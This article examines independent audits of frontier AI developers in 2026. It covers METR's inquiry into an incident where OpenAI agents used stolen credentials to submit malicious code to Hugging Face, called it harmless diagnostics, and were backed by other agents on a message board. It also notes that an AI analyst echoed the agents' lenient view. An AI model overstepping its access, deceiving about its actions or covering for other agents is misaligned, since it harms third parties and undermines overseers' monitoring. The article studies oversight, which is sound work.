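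For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the test transcripts from the two models that mentioned the message board. The investigators repeated their check and estimated that they now had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

The investigators had asked for broader data from OpenAI so they could form their own picture of the incident and depend less on OpenAI's view. Other auditors could use the same check wherever two records of the same events exist, since one record can reveal gaps in the other. METR says each return visit greatly improved its understanding, but the investigators gained time as well as data, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

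METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and asked for their impressions of what the agents had done, so they weren't isolated from OpenAI's opinions. But they didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, and one of them writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they started a week before OpenAI's public talk about the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also names the internal research model as the main cause. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate inquiries, because METR relied on OpenAI's data and OpenAI's report drew on METR's investigation.

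### An AI analyst with the suspect's point of view

Most of the transcripts were too long to read, often millions of tokens each, so METR's investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Although METR was organisationally independent of OpenAI in some respects, its AI analysts therefore shared a model with some of the agents they were judging.

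According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and described the submission as harmless diagnostics. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it said the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

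This resembles the way a generator's reasoning swayed judges in Tu and colleagues' experiment. But METR didn't compare analysts that saw the reasoning with analysts that saw only the actions, so something else may have caused the lenient summaries. The investigators couldn't hide the reasoning entirely, since one of their seven questions was about how the agents had reasoned. But one fresh session could describe what an agent did from its actions alone, and another could examine why.

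### Influence without a fee

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR could say publicly if OpenAI had removed something important that the report didn't describe. It stated that no redaction had mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

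The investigators also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgment calls in editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR's refusal of payment removes one source of influence, but METR still needs continued access, which the developer can deny.

The access also fell short of what METR wants for a full investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed staff and read most of the relevant transcripts, but they couldn't run the main model, and how training had produced the behaviour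 was out of scope.

### Starting from the developer's own conclusion

In other work, METR starts from a conclusion that the developer has already written down. For example, it reviews some of the reports Anthropic publishes on the risks of its models. For its review of a 2025 pilot report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

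A reviewer can read the developer's argument first and still disagree with it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report and decided that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

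A review of this kind can show that an argument is weak, but it's less suited to finding a danger that the argument never mentions. Similarly, readers in Chen and colleagues' experiment often accepted a consistent analysis that overlooked another answer. METR did raise a possibility that Anthropic had missed, that AI could substantially speed up AI research at an earlier stage than the report considered. We can't tell from one such review what METR would have concluded if it had assessed the risk before reading the report.

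### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to a more permanent arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). "Embedded evaluators" from outside the company would have ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that they would have desks, access badges and company laptops, and that Anthropic couldn't redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would also give evaluators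 employee-level access.

The companies then had to agree on terms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October to protect their trade secrets. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this description of its demands didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

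Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted information.

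Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so it also starts from Anthropic's conclusions.

The funding differs as well. METR says in its *Featured Research* that it doesn't accept compensation for this kind of work, though companies provide access and computing. Anthropic directly pays Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the same developer.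 Accenture has more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than the fee for one audit, though Faculty may still do excellent work.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators get much less access than employees. They can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR will study one large training run and set its own priorities within it. Transluce, another evaluator, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

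Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess four reassuring claims, such as that training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This guards against mistaking one person's opinion for a fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep some testimony out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so.

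thezvi's most important objection is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. More access wouldn't fix this, since an evaluator can't report on a question that the agreement leaves out.

### Audits required by law

All of these arrangements are voluntary, as is the September White House document in which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Illinois has made audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines whether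 the developer complied with the Act and had effective internal controls for doing so.

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. But according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act.

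They do less about the developer's power to choose its auditor. An auditor may still hope for next year's contract even if its fee doesn't depend on this year's verdict. Because the audit checks compliance, it has to begin with the developer's own framework and reports. A company could comply fully with a framework that overlooks an important danger, and an auditor who only checked compliance would have no reason to object.

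The public will see little of the evidence. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the developer has 30 days to publish a "high-level summary" of the audit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. An auditor might take more care if a later auditor could read the full report, as Chinese audit partners seemed to do when a successor was about to take over.

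### Who chooses the auditor, and what comes first

The arrangements of 2026 differ more in access than in who controls the appointment.

| Arrangement | What the auditor may see | Appointment and pay | When the developer's conclusions arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face incident | Transcripts, messages and staff, but not the main model | By agreement with OpenAI; no fee, free computing | Staff impressions during the work; OpenAI's report only at publication |
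| METR inside Anthropic | About as much as internal risk teams, with three exceptions | Anthropic chooses; METR takes no fee | Probably available from the start |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and staff | OpenAI chooses | At the start, as claims to assess |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | All reasonably necessary materials, unredacted | Developer chooses and pays | At the start, as the framework and reports to check |

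Of the kinds of independence that NASA distinguishes in software verification, financial independence has received the most attention and managerial independence the least. METR can refuse a fee, but it can't decide alone which questions to investigate at OpenAI. A law could let a regulator appoint the auditor or add questions to the audit's scope. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes auditing and embedded evaluators, and DLA Piper reports that a discussion draft of a federal law is also under consideration.

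The order in which evaluators see evidence is easier to change, because that requires no new law or additional access. Before reading a developer's risk report, an evaluator could write down which dangers it expects the report to cover and what evidence would convince it that each was under control. Apollo, for example, might list the ways training could reward subversion before reading OpenAI's reasons for thinking it hadn't. The evaluator would then receive everything, including the developer's argument, and could publish its original list alongside its conclusions.
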